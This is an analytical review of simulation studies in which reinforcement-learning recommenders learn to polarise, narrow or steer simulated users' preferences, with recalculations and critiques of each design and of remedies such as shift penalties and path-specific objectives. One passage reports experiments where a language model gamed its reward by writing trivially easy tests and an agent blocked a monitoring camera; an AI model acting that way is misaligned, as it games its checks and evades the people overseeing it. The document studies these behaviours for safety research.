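Both rules are consistent with the finding that opposing views make people more partisan. But that finding doesn't show whether people whose views have hardened read more from their own side, less from the other side, or both. For their rule, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that they read more from their own side. If they had assumed instead that people read less from the other side, their recommender would probably have left its users' preferences alone once it had identified them.

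### A baseline that also polarises

For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran two simpler recommenders. One chose all its articles at random. The other, which they call the baseline, chose at random for the first third of the session and then always picked the source with the highest click rate so far. The baseline got about as many clicks as the trained recommender.

They argue that the concern is stronger if policies that don't exploit user tampering can earn similar rewards, because the recommender then didn't need to polarise anyone to do well. It still learned the polarising policy, with only small variations, each time they retrained it.

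But the baseline also gains clicks from polarisation. Ten random choices include 3.3 right-wing articles on average. For the strong-left user, with p averaging 1.055, these raise the left-wing click rate from 0.4 to about 0.48. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention that such policies may make "a handful of 'polarising' recommendations by chance", but a rough calculation suggests that those few recommendations greatly affect the comparison.

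| Recommender, with the strong-left user | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| Ten random articles, then left-wing ones, with no polarisation rule | 10.0 |
| Seven articles for profiling, then left-wing ones | 11.0 |
| Ten random articles, then left-wing ones | 11.7 |
| Seven articles for profiling, eight right-wing, then left-wing ones | 11.8 |

These figures are calculated from the simulation's rules and the approximate length of each phase, not read off the published plots. They assume that profiling consists of equal numbers of centrist and left-wing articles and that the recommender identifies the user correctly.

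Under these assumptions, about 1.7 of the baseline's 11.7 clicks come from polarisation. A fairer benchmark is a recommender that profiles the user and then serves articles from the user's own side, without showing any opposing articles. The learned policy beats it by about 0.8 clicks per session, a gain of roughly 7%.

The margin is small, but Q-learning searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, however close the second-best policy is. Kasirzadeh and Evans's report that retraining kept leading to the same behaviour is therefore good evidence that polarising was the best policy in their simulated world. It is much weaker evidence about whether recommenders in general tend to learn such policies.

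### The comparison that the definition requires

Under the study's definition, showing that a recommender exploits user tampering requires comparing it with π′, the policy it would have learned if articles had no effect on preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report training such a recommender. They infer exploitation from the behaviour, because a recommender that shows many articles the user is unlikely to click, and then switches to the other side, appears to be giving up clicks now for more later.

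The inference is very likely correct. With the polarisation rule switched off, each right-wing article shown to the strong-left user would reduce clicks by 0.3 with no compensating gain. Training would therefore not favour showing these articles after the profiling phase, so the recommender's choices would differ from those of the original.

The definition is hard to apply literally because it requires a difference in only one state. Training involves chance, and many of the almost two million possible records will come up too rarely for the recommender to learn much about them. Even two recommenders trained in the same world would probably differ in at least one state, which would satisfy the definition. A better test would be to train several recommenders with the rule and several without it, then compare how often each group shows opposing articles to users it has already profiled. Kasirzadeh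 and Evans have released their code and a trained recommender, so other researchers could run this test.

Even then, the result would not settle the role of reward coupling, because switching off the polarisation rule stops users both from becoming more partisan and from clicking more. If the polarising phase disappeared, we would not know which of these two effects it had depended on. Training a recommender under the modified rule from the previous calculation would separate them, since users under that rule still become more partisan but their best attainable click rate stays the same.

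### What the simulation was for

Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their model is simple. They write that they wanted an environment in which they could test for user tampering "given the potential for polarisation", and did not intend to simulate polarisation in much detail. They conclude that the simulation was useful for showing that a recommender can exploit user tampering, but less useful for understanding how this would happen in a real context.

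The paper concludes that its results should raise significant safety concerns about recommenders on public media platforms, and it urges significant caution in deploying ones that use reinforcement learning. The simulation supports that advice only to the extent that real users, like the simulated ones, click more as they become more partisan.

Others have cited the result without that condition. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis that builds on the study, Sparr (2022) introduces that study by saying that the concern about recommenders polarising users "has been empirically demonstrated". In the next paragraph, Sparr describes the finding more carefully, as something that happens when opposing views have a polarising effect. That description still includes only the preference dynamics. Under the modified rule, opposing views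 still polarise users, but the recommender gets fewer clicks by showing them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest making the simulation more realistic, including by adding more sources, users with more complex preferences, longer sessions and deep Q-learning. Under the existing rule, longer sessions would increase the reward from polarising users. They also propose making the simulated effects on users closer to those observed in real people. For reward coupling, that would require data on how often people click before and after their views harden, including on articles from the other side.

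## What happens when some preferences make users more predictable?

Polarised users were worth more in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation because they clicked more often. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, every user picks exactly one item at every step, so all users click equally often. Some users are still worth more because they more reliably pick what they like. The study, which Russell co-authored, puts his argument about predictable users into equations. A short earlier version, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), uses making users more predictable as its example of manipulative behaviour.

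### Preferences on a circle

Preferences and items of content in this simulation are both angles between 0° and 360°. The angles have no fixed meaning, though Carroll and colleagues picture them in their conference slides as a range from sensationalised news to dry journalism. The preference u and the item x are represented as vectors of length 1, and engagement is their inner product u·x, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. An item scores 1 if it points the same way as the preference, 0 if it is at right angles to it, and −1 if it is on the opposite side of the circle.

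The recommender offers a slate, which is a mix of content with some kinds of item more common than others. The user then picks one item according to a logit rule, a common model of choice in economics:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β u·x)

The number β sets how closely users' choices follow their preferences. When β is 0, users ignore their preferences and pick in proportion to what the slate contains. As β rises, their choices cluster more around the items they like best. The paper calls β a temperature, but here a higher value means less randomness.

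### Where predictability earns reward

β could have been the same for every user. Carroll and colleagues instead made it depend on where the user's preference lies, with one local peak of 1 at 80° and another of 4 at 270°. They did this, they write, to showcase the incentive to make users more predictable. This is where reward coupling enters the simulation.

We can calculate its size by giving two users the same slate, an even mix of everything on the circle. Their choices then follow a von Mises distribution, the circular counterpart of the bell curve, centred on their preference. Expected engagement is I₁(β)/I₀(β), where I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions. This is about 0.45 for the user at 80° and 0.86 for the user at 270°. The second user gets almost twice as much engagement from the same slate, only because they choose more carefully.

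But a recommender can do better than an even mix. To make training easier, Carroll and colleagues let it choose among six slates, each centred on a different angle with a standard deviation of 60°. The best attainable engagement, which corresponds to m(θ) here, depends on how closely a slate can match the user.

| What the slate contains | Engagement, β = 1 | Engagement, β = 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
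| An even mix of all content | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Content centred on the user's preference, with a 60° spread | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Only the item that matches the preference exactly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

These are calculations from the published equations, and the last row wasn't an option in the experiment. It still matters because a recommender that knows the user's preference and can offer a single item leaves the user no chance to choose wrongly, so it earns as much reward from careless users as from careful ones. The coupling therefore depends on two design choices, a β that varies around the circle and slates too broad to determine what the user picks.

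The incentive to steer users also depends on what the recommender is rewarded for. Here the reward is expected engagement, meaning how well the chosen item fits the user's current preference, which a real platform can't observe directly. If the reward had been clicks, every user would have supplied one per step, and no region of the circle would have yielded a higher reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that forcing users to pick something is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to pick nothing. With that option, the click reward would again depend on users' preferences. If the option scored 0 and were as prominent as the whole slate, users offered an even mix would click 56% of the time with β at 1 and 92% with β at 4.

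### Users who drift on their own

The preference dynamics come from economics. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) propose that people adopt worldviews partly based on how those worldviews will make them judge their later experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight people give to their current worldview relative to the one they expect to have.

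Carroll and colleagues adapt this to a feed. At each step, the simulated user considers possible new preferences and imagines what they would pick with each one from the feed they expect to see. The user scores these picks, giving a weight of 0.9 to their present preference and 0.1 to the new one. Preferences with higher scores are more likely to become the user's next preference. Users therefore drift towards preferences they expect their feed to satisfy.

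The recommender influences the user's preferences through the user's expectations. After each slate, the user expects later feeds to contain even more of whatever was most common in it. The simulation cubes the shares of content in the slate, so a slate with a 60° spread leads the user to expect one with a spread of about 35°. A run of slates centred slightly to one side of the user's preference makes it convenient for the user to shift their preference that way.

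Users who choose more precisely expect to get more out of a feed, so the precision peaks around 80° and 270° attract users even when the recommender isn't trying to move anyone. All the users start near 130°, which is 50° from the lower peak at 80° and 140° from the higher one at 270°. For a user at 130° who expects an even mix, adopting a preference at 80° scores about 0.30, and adopting one at 270° scores about −0.51. The high precision at 270° makes its score worse, because the user would reliably pick items they currently dislike. Under a recommender that shows random slates, users mostly drift towards 80°.

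### Where the recommenders took them

Carroll and colleagues used the same software to train two recommenders, one long-horizon with a discount factor of 0.99 and one myopic with a discount factor of 0. Both used proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that improves a neural network's policy in small steps. This method is not guaranteed to find the best policy, so its success in this experiment is some evidence that ordinary training can discover a plan for steering users when steering increases reward.

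The long-horizon recommender shifted users' preferences away from their starting points and concentrated them around 270°. Its total engagement per session averaged 7.49 over 1,000 simulated sessions, compared with 5.71 for the myopic recommender. If these sessions had ten steps, like those in the study's dataset, the averages per recommendation were about 0.75 and 0.57.

When the same choices are scored by the preferences users had at the start, however, the long-horizon recommender gets −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. The long-horizon score is near zero because later picks that clashed with users' original tastes roughly cancelled out early ones that suited them. A pick at 270°, for example, scores −0.77 for someone who started at 130°. Carroll and colleagues also scored the choices by the preferences users would have developed under random slates, which gave the long-horizon recommender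 −1.09 and the myopic one 2.01. Under random slates, users would have ended up near 80°, almost exactly opposite the content that the long-horizon recommender had led them to prefer.

The myopic recommender also pushed users towards 270°, though much less strongly, and in its case this was incidental drift.

In their discussion, Carroll and colleagues say that they chose the setup "such that an RL system would act on its incentives to manipulate preferences", and that not all real settings will have this property. At least one account of the work omitted this condition. CITRIS, a University of California research institute to which two of the authors belong, announced that the study had "revealed" attempts by some recommenders to manipulate what people like, believe and feel. The study did not test deployed recommenders or real users.

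### If every user were equally predictable

Suppose β were the same everywhere on the circle. Carroll and colleagues report no experiment with a constant β, so what follows is a deduction from the equations.

If the recommender could centre a slate on any angle, the circle would be completely symmetrical. Rotating the user's preference, the slate and the user's expectations by the same amount would leave every probability and reward unchanged. A user at 270° would yield as much reward as one at 130°, so the recommender would gain nothing by steering someone from one to the other.

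The six fixed slates make some preferences slightly easier to serve than others. A user whose preference lies at the centre of a slate is easier to serve than one halfway between two slates, who is up to 30° from either. The difference is about 0.04 per recommendation with β at 1 (0.74 against 0.70), and about 0.01 with β at 4. A long-horizon recommender might therefore nudge users' preferences towards the nearest slate. It might also try to keep those preferences stable, because it has to infer them from users' choices, which is harder when they change. Neither incentive is a reason to move a user 140° round the circle to 270° in particular.

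The users' own drift would also change. If β were the same everywhere, a user who expects an even mix would have no more reason to move clockwise than anticlockwise. Preferences would still wander, and a feed centred on one kind of content would still pull users towards it, but 80° and 270° would no longer attract anyone.

A constant β thus removes both the extra reward at 270° and users' tendency to settle there. If a recommender trained with a constant β left its users near 130°, we couldn't tell from that result alone how much of the original movement came from the recommender's reward and how much from the users' own dynamics. The calculation does show that the destination comes from the β curve. If the designers had put the higher peak at 130°, where users start, the same training would have rewarded the recommender for keeping them there.

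### A penalty for unnatural shifts

Most of the paper presents a method for predicting how a new recommender would change users' preferences and for discouraging changes that look unsafe. This part doesn't depend on some users being worth more than others.

The penalty compares two scores for the items that users actually chose. One is engagement under the preferences that users have after interacting with the recommender, and the other is engagement under some reference preferences that the designers consider safe:

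D = Σ (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ^safe)

If the recommender has taught users to like things they would otherwise have disliked, the first score is high, the second is low, and D is large. As references, Carroll and colleagues use the user's initial preferences and what they call natural preference shifts, which are the preferences the same user would have developed with random slates. Ideally they would have used how preferences change in a person who could see and process all available content, but they used random slates because nobody can collect data on such a person.

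Subtracting one third of each of the two penalties from engagement leaves the average of engagement under current, initial and natural preferences. The penalised recommenders were trained on that average. These results come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, with the true preferences available for scoring.

| Choices scored by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
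|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalty stopped the long-horizon recommender from driving users to 270°. This recommender unsurprisingly has the highest sum, because it was trained to maximise it. Its engagement was 30% lower than that of the unpenalised version, a drop Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, though it was only about 8% lower than that of the ordinary myopic recommender. The penalty raised the myopic recommender's engagement. A myopic system doesn't maximise the session total with or without the penalty, and they call its behaviour under the penalised objective somewhat arbitrary.

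D can be negative, so it isn't a distance in the usual sense. Under the penalised long-horizon recommender, users' preferences shifted somewhat, but the chosen items fitted their initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). A low penalty therefore means that users would have been reasonably happy with the content if their preferences hadn't changed, but it doesn't guarantee that their preferences stayed the same.

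### Learning the users from their choices

To calculate the penalty, a platform would need to know preferences it can't observe, including ones users would have had under a different recommender. Carroll and colleagues estimated them with a transformer, a neural network suited to sequences. They generated 10,000 sessions of ten steps each and used 7,500 for training and the rest for testing.

The network takes the slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preference. The logit rule converts this into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices, without giving it the true preferences. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it choose a slate, draw a simulated choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat.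 Another version of the network estimates the user's initial preferences from later choices, so the researchers can simulate how the same user's preferences would have changed with random slates.

On the test sessions, the network predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used full knowledge of the users' dynamics. A harder test was whether the learned users alone were enough to train and score a recommender, as a cautious company might want to do before a launch. The figures below are the sums of the three scores.

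| Long-horizon recommender | Trained on | True score | Score estimated by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | True users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| No penalty | Learned users | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With penalty | True users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| With penalty | Learned users | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The network scored both penalised recommenders well above both unpenalised ones, which is the comparison that matters most for deciding what to deploy. But it overestimated the scores of the unpenalised pair. For the one trained on learned users, it estimated a score of 1.48 by natural preferences, when the true score was −1.83. An error like that could lead a company with no better recommender for comparison to think a harmful one was mildly beneficial.

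The data were also convenient because they resembled the random baseline that the network later had to predict. Half the sessions came from slates picked at random, and most of the slates in the other half were an even mix. But logs from a real platform come mostly from recommenders trained to please people. Carroll and colleagues hope a company's records would cover enough different recommenders to make up for this.

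A more basic difficulty is that the researchers gave the network the choice rule, including how β varies around the circle, so it only had to learn how preferences change. It didn't have to discover that users at 270° are more predictable. A version with the wrong β curve still did nearly as well as exact calculation, but larger errors made the results worse. Errors in the choice rule also made predictions of users' choices less accurate, which a company could check in its own data. The method can therefore be used whether or not reward coupling exists, but whoever applies it must have a reasonable idea of how precisely people with different tastes choose.

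### Which changes count as natural?

The choice of reference preferences is the most disputed part of the proposal. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) calls the reasoning behind the penalty promising but its execution "lacking". Random slates are a practical substitute for natural development, and some people welcome the changes that recommended content causes. The paper argues that only a user's meta-preferences, their preferences about what to prefer, can separate welcome changes from manipulative ones.

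The random baseline in this simulation isn't neutral either. Users who see random slates drift to 80° because the designers put a peak in β there. The penalised recommender is therefore rewarded partly for matching a drift caused by the same curve that made steering profitable. With a constant β, the natural preferences would have spread out around 130°, and the penalty would have favoured those preferences instead.

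In 2024, Carroll and colleagues found faults in both references. Judging everything by initial preferences can lock people into tastes they would have outgrown. Using the preferences they would develop naturally gives up on helping them improve beyond those, and it can still reward influence. The paper adapts the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves the preferences he would naturally have kept will push him into poetry, and so give him preferences he wouldn't otherwise have had.

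*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also compares preferences with a baseline, but uses the comparison to limit how far and how fast a system may shift them. It leaves the baseline open because what is appropriate depends on a person's culture and stage of development. Where preferences can't be observed, it suggests comparing how people would act in the same fixed situation after different histories. A platform could then look for changes in its users without first assuming how precisely they choose. Carroll and colleagues had also considered a measure based on behaviour, but rejected it because it wouldn't distinguish what people like from what they happen to pick.

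## What can a simulation show when the incentive is built in on purpose?

In the user-tampering study and the circle simulation, the designers' rules made steering profitable, and the recommenders then learned to steer. Krueger and colleagues also built a news recommender with changeable users, but they openly stated that the users change "by construction". They wanted to know which training methods produce a program that exploits such changes when doing so improves its results.

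Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users are interested in or by changing who uses the service, as when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put moderates off. Such shifts are not always bad. A collision warning system is meant to prevent crashes, so if it works, its own data will contain fewer of them.

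An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, with enough capacity and training, would acquire the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner engages in the behaviour. A myopic training method may hide an incentive that is present, and a learner may fail to pursue a revealed one because the task is too hard.

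### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues wrote two tests in which a learner can improve later results by doing slightly worse now, and passes if it doesn't. The tests are simple enough that any learner to which this incentive was revealed would almost certainly pursue it.

The first is a prediction problem. Each round, the learner predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for both. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first number is noisy in one state of the environment and exactly zero in the other. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

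Suppose the first number also has a variance of 1 when it is noisy. A learner that always predicts zero then has an expected squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to the error but removes 1 from the next round's error, so the total falls to 1.25 from the second round on. Gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, so it pulls the second prediction back towards zero without accounting for the later reduction.

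The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point, so any learner with a discount factor above 0.5 should cooperate, while a myopic learner should always defect. Krueger and colleagues trained a learner with REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it, and set the discount factor to 0. The learner defected, as they intended, although always cooperating would have averaged 0 per round instead of −0.5.

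### How an outer loop reveals the incentive

The results changed when population-based training was added. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method to tune settings such as the learning rate while a network is still training. The method trains many learners in parallel. Periodically, an outer loop compares their performance, copies the weights and settings of a stronger learner to a weaker one, and slightly changes the copied settings before training continues. The score used for the comparison can differ from the quantity that the inner training improves.

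In Krueger and colleagues' version, the outer loop replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth after every T steps. It scores each learner only on its error or reward at the last of those steps, so the outer loop has no explicit long-term goal. But by the last step, a learner's earlier choices have affected its environment. A learner that happens to predict 0.6 for the second number will usually have a lower total error than the others, because the first number has become easy to predict. The outer loop then copies that learner, including the weights that produce the prediction of 0.6.

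Learners often failed both tests when populations were large and intervals were short. Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to select, and large populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying.

Learners failed even when T was 1, so the outer loop's longer view can't fully explain the failures. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperators tend to score 0 and defectors −0.5. To test the two explanations separately, they replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE, which maximised the sum of the last T rewards. Learners then cooperated only when T was greater than 1, which supports the longer-view explanation.

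The correlation experiment used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. The learner estimates the value of each move by averaging the rewards that followed it. Because it usually repeats its moves, most of its defections follow other defections and look unrewarding. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but this required starting it with an invented memory of defecting twice in a row and a first round that treated its previous move as cooperation. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect.

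They also proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then loses the half point, while the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Because the outer loop ranks learners against each other, helping a rival lowers the cooperator's own chance of being copied. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, though with an interval of 1, groups of 10 learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

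### The recommendation environment

The news environment has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user visits, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks an article.

| Element | Role | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, g | More loyal types of user visit more often | After a visit, rises by 0.03 times that user type's interest in the top article |
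| Interests, W | Users click articles they are more interested in more often | Interest in the top article rises by 0.003, then all ten interests are rescaled |

The simulation randomly draws the visitor's type x with probabilities proportional to e^g, then draws the clicked article with probabilities proportional to e^W for that type. The rescaling keeps the squares of each user type's ten interests summing to 1.

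The recommender is a small neural network that receives the visitor's type and predicts which type of article the visitor will click. It trains on its prediction errors and chooses the top article at random according to its predicted probabilities. Every visit produces exactly one click, so the recommender can't gain clicks by changing visitors and can only become more accurate.

The intended way to raise accuracy is to learn what each type of user likes. Another way is to change their interests. If cooking is already a user type's favourite subject, every cooking article at the top raises its interest in cooking, and the rescaling lowers its interest in everything else, so its clicks become easier to predict. The best attainable accuracy for a user type is the probability that it clicks its favourite. Under the published equations, that probability ranges from 10% when interests are equal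 to about 24% when they are as concentrated as possible. This difference corresponds to reward coupling here. Replacing an interest in cooking with an equally strong interest in sport would not raise accuracy, because accuracy depends on how concentrated interests are, not on their subject.

The recommender can also become more accurate if its audience changes. Suppose it can predict one group's clicks 80% of the time and another's 40%. If the groups visit equally often, its accuracy is 60%. If the first group comes to make up 90% of visits, accuracy rises to 76%, even though nobody's interests have changed. The loyalty rule shifts the audience towards users who are easier to predict. When the recommender shows people their favourite subject, a visit adds 0.03 to the loyalty of a user type interested in only one subject, but less than 0.01 to that of a type equally interested in all ten.

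Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using 20 learners in each. The training selected learners on accuracy every ten steps and didn't adjust any settings. With it, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Interests also changed more overall, as measured by the angle between each user type's initial and current interests. In most runs, a single type of user dominated the audience after a few hundred steps.

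A recommender that predicts well shows people their favourites more often, which concentrates their interests whatever the training method. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with and without the outer loop at equal accuracy. Those with the outer loop caused more change above 60% accuracy and less at low accuracy. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

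The published click rule limits every predictor to about 24% accuracy, so the experiments, which reported accuracies above 60%, must have used a sharper rule or measured accuracy differently. The equations are therefore a better guide to why interests concentrate than to how much they change. Two recommenders with equal accuracy may also differ in skill, because one may have predicted well while the other's users had become more predictable. A cleaner comparison would keep the outer loop but stop it from rewarding changed interests.

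Context swapping didn't provide that comparison. It mainly slowed learning when used without population-based training, and had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed when used with it. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the 20 copies of the environment drifting apart, so that the right recommendation in one copy may be wrong in another. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting is the better myopic move in every copy.

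### Scoring a recommender as if nobody had changed

Farquhar and colleagues used the same environment in 2022 to test a different remedy, the path-specific objective. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective scores each action as if it did not affect the person's position, so the agent gains nothing by pushing the person and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will take the short path.

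In general, the designers choose a default action and estimate how the part of the world they want to protect would develop under it. They then score the agent's real action as if that part followed its default course, while letting everything else respond. The agent has no incentive to change the protected part, but it also has none to prevent changes that would happen anyway. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes a way to "hide incentives" by optimising with a causal model that deliberately leaves out some effects on the user.

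For the news recommender, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty, since they saw nothing wrong with building loyalty through good service. They changed only the score the outer loop uses to select recommenders. One version calculated the score as if users' interests had stayed at their starting values, and another as if a random recommender had been choosing the articles. A third calculated it as if each user's favourite had grown slightly more popular at every step.

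They also changed the reward so that each click earns 1, and a user clicks the recommended article with a probability equal to their interest in it. If the interests are rescaled as before, the best attainable click rate is about 0.32 for a user equally interested in all ten subjects and 1 for a user interested in only one. The click rate therefore has a built-in incentive to narrow people's interests.

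All three versions reduced the change in interests by the end of training, with little effect on accuracy. The version based on a random recommender did slightly better than the others. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as expected, because the objective didn't protect it. Every group used the same outer loop, so these results are better evidence than the comparison at equal accuracy that part of the original change came from rewarding recommenders for it.

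Farquhar and colleagues also tested context swapping. It slowed the change in interests at first, because the recommenders learned more slowly, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and produced more change. The researchers point out that each recommender regularly returns to environments it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

The path-specific objective, like the penalty on unnatural preference shifts, is harder to apply to real people than to simulated ones. Experiments can identify the quantity it needs only for effects a single step ahead.

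Even with the new objective, interests kept changing. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world stable if actions that aren't aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. The users in this environment aren't stable, because they become more interested in whatever they see. A random recommender changed their interests somewhat, and an accurate one did so faster because it showed them the same subjects repeatedly. Removing the incentive to change people therefore doesn't make such an environment safe. In practice, a designer would also need evidence about how people respond to recommendations that aren't meant to change them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that political beliefs may be fairly stable.

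Carroll and colleagues prefer a broader definition of an incentive to influence people, which includes some effects that the causal-diagram definition treats as accidental. The broader definition suits anyone concerned mainly with what happens to users, but a designer choosing a remedy still needs to distinguish steering from incidental drift.

### Why the comparison is not circular

Krueger and colleagues' simulation can show the effect of a training method, because both groups of recommenders face the same users under the same rules. The built-in incentive can't by itself explain why one group changes its users more than the other, so the difference must come from the training method. The comparison needs the incentive, because without it even a learner willing to give up present accuracy for later gains would gain nothing by changing users. It would be circular to present the result as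 a discovery about people, since the users were built to become more predictable and the recommenders were rewarded for predicting them.

The two small tests support the general conclusion that a learner trained only on immediate results does not always behave myopically, because one clear counterexample is enough to establish this, however artificial it is.

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, distinguish simulations that model a real place from simulations that serve as experiments. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay to predict the effects of a dam, so its currents had to match the real ones. Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation looks very little like a city, but it shows that individuals' preferences about their neighbours are enough to produce segregation. An experiment of this kind needs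 control, so that researchers can trace any change in the result to a single cause.

More recent work uses the same design with language models. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a model write tests for a program and then write the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so simple that bad code passed. Their myopic method, which rewarded each step separately, earned less measured reward but produced better programs, judged by tests the model hadn't written. In a second task, an agent could block a camera with one box and then score twice by pushing both boxes into a hole. It left the camera alone when trained with a horizon of one step, but learned to block it with a longer horizon. The researchers built both loopholes themselves, so the experiments show which methods exploit a loophole, but not how many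 loopholes a real task contains.

The results of even a controlled comparison can depend on details of the setup. When Winecoff and colleagues replicated a simulation of whether recommenders make users more alike, they changed one line of code that determined which pairs of users to compare. In the original, every recommender made people's behaviour more similar than an ideal one would. After the change, two of the main algorithms made it less similar. Krueger and colleagues report that their own results hold in the news environment only if the types of user start out about equally common and the audience changes faster than individual interests. The amount of extra change in the news environment depends on these conditions, but the conclusion that an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive does not, because the simpler tests also support it.

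Predicting how real users would behave requires facts that the comparison assumes, including whether narrower interests make people easier to predict and how quickly recommendations narrow those interests. In this environment, the designers set both through the click rule and the update of 0.003 per article. Changing those rules could reverse the incentive even if both training methods stayed the same.

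The finding about outer loops could still matter to companies. A company that runs several recommenders on separate groups of users for months, then keeps the one with the most engagement, is also selecting on results that each recommender's influence helped to produce. It therefore has reason to check for steering even if every recommender in the trial is myopic. But this selection would favour recommenders that narrow people's interests only if people with narrower interests engage more.

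## What happens when clicks depend only on how well content fits the user?

The recommenders in the earlier simulations gained from moving users because some users clicked more, chose more reliably or were easier to predict. Sparr's 2022 master's thesis comes closest to an experiment without that advantage. Sparr asked whether someone could deliberately design a recommender to change political beliefs. For comparison, the thesis includes an agent rewarded for any click, in a simulation where a moderate clicks a perfectly matched article as often as an extremist does.

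### Beliefs and articles on one line

Each user has a belief b between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and each article has a bias c on the same scale. Sparr draws 55% of the users from a bell curve centred on −0.5 and the rest from one centred on 0.3, excluding beliefs below −0.8 or above 0.8. The recommender has no access to b. It chooses one of seven equally wide categories, from far left to far right, and the simulation picks a random article from that category.

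Clicks depend on the distance between the article and the user, d = c − b:

P(click) = p_max × [ σ(w / |d|) ]^s

Here w is the user's open-mindedness, s controls how the click rate falls with distance, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Sparr adds a tiny constant to |d| to avoid dividing by zero. As the distance approaches zero, the click probability approaches p_max, whether the user is at −0.8 or at 0. If the recommender could always pick an article at zero distance from the user, the best attainable click rate, m(θ), would therefore be the same for every belief.

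The recommender can only pick a category, so a user in the middle of one is a little easier to serve than a user on a boundary. The recommended article is on average 0.07 away from the first user and 0.14 away from the second. A recommender can therefore gain something by nudging users towards the nearest midpoint, but it gains nothing by moving them from the centre to the extremes.

The preference dynamics use the same distance:

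change in b = d(1 − d²) / f² × malleability × trust × e

The polarisation factor f and the user's malleability set the size of the change. Trust, which Sparr calls engagement, starts at 0 and grows with each click, so articles have no effect on someone who has never clicked. The last factor, e, slows movement towards the ends of the scale. It equals 1 − b² when an article pushes the user outwards and 1 otherwise.

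The sign of d(1 − d²) determines which way an article moves the user, where d is the article's distance to the user's right. An article 0.3 to the right gives 0.27, which draws the user towards it. At a distance of 1 the effect is zero, and an article 1.2 to the right gives −0.53, which pushes the user left. The simulation includes both attraction to nearby views and the repulsion that Kasirzadeh and Evans took from the Twitter experiment. Articles can polarise these users, but this doesn't make them click more.

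### Five recommenders with the same users

Sparr tested each recommender on the same 1,000 simulated users for up to 500 recommendations. Users who rarely click become dissatisfied and may leave. The hand-written baseline samples the categories for 25 recommendations, favouring those that get more clicks, then shows whichever category has the highest click rate so far. The other three non-random agents are deep Q-networks. They receive the last 100 recommendations and responses as input, and lose a point if the user leaves.

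| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left | Beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 100% | Almost unchanged |
| Hand-written baseline | 0.61 | 20% | Seven narrow groups |
| Trained on any click | 0.60 | 15% | Peaks near −0.5 and 0.25 |
| Trained on clicks on far-left and far-right articles | 0.59 | 18% | Groups near −0.8 and 0.8 |
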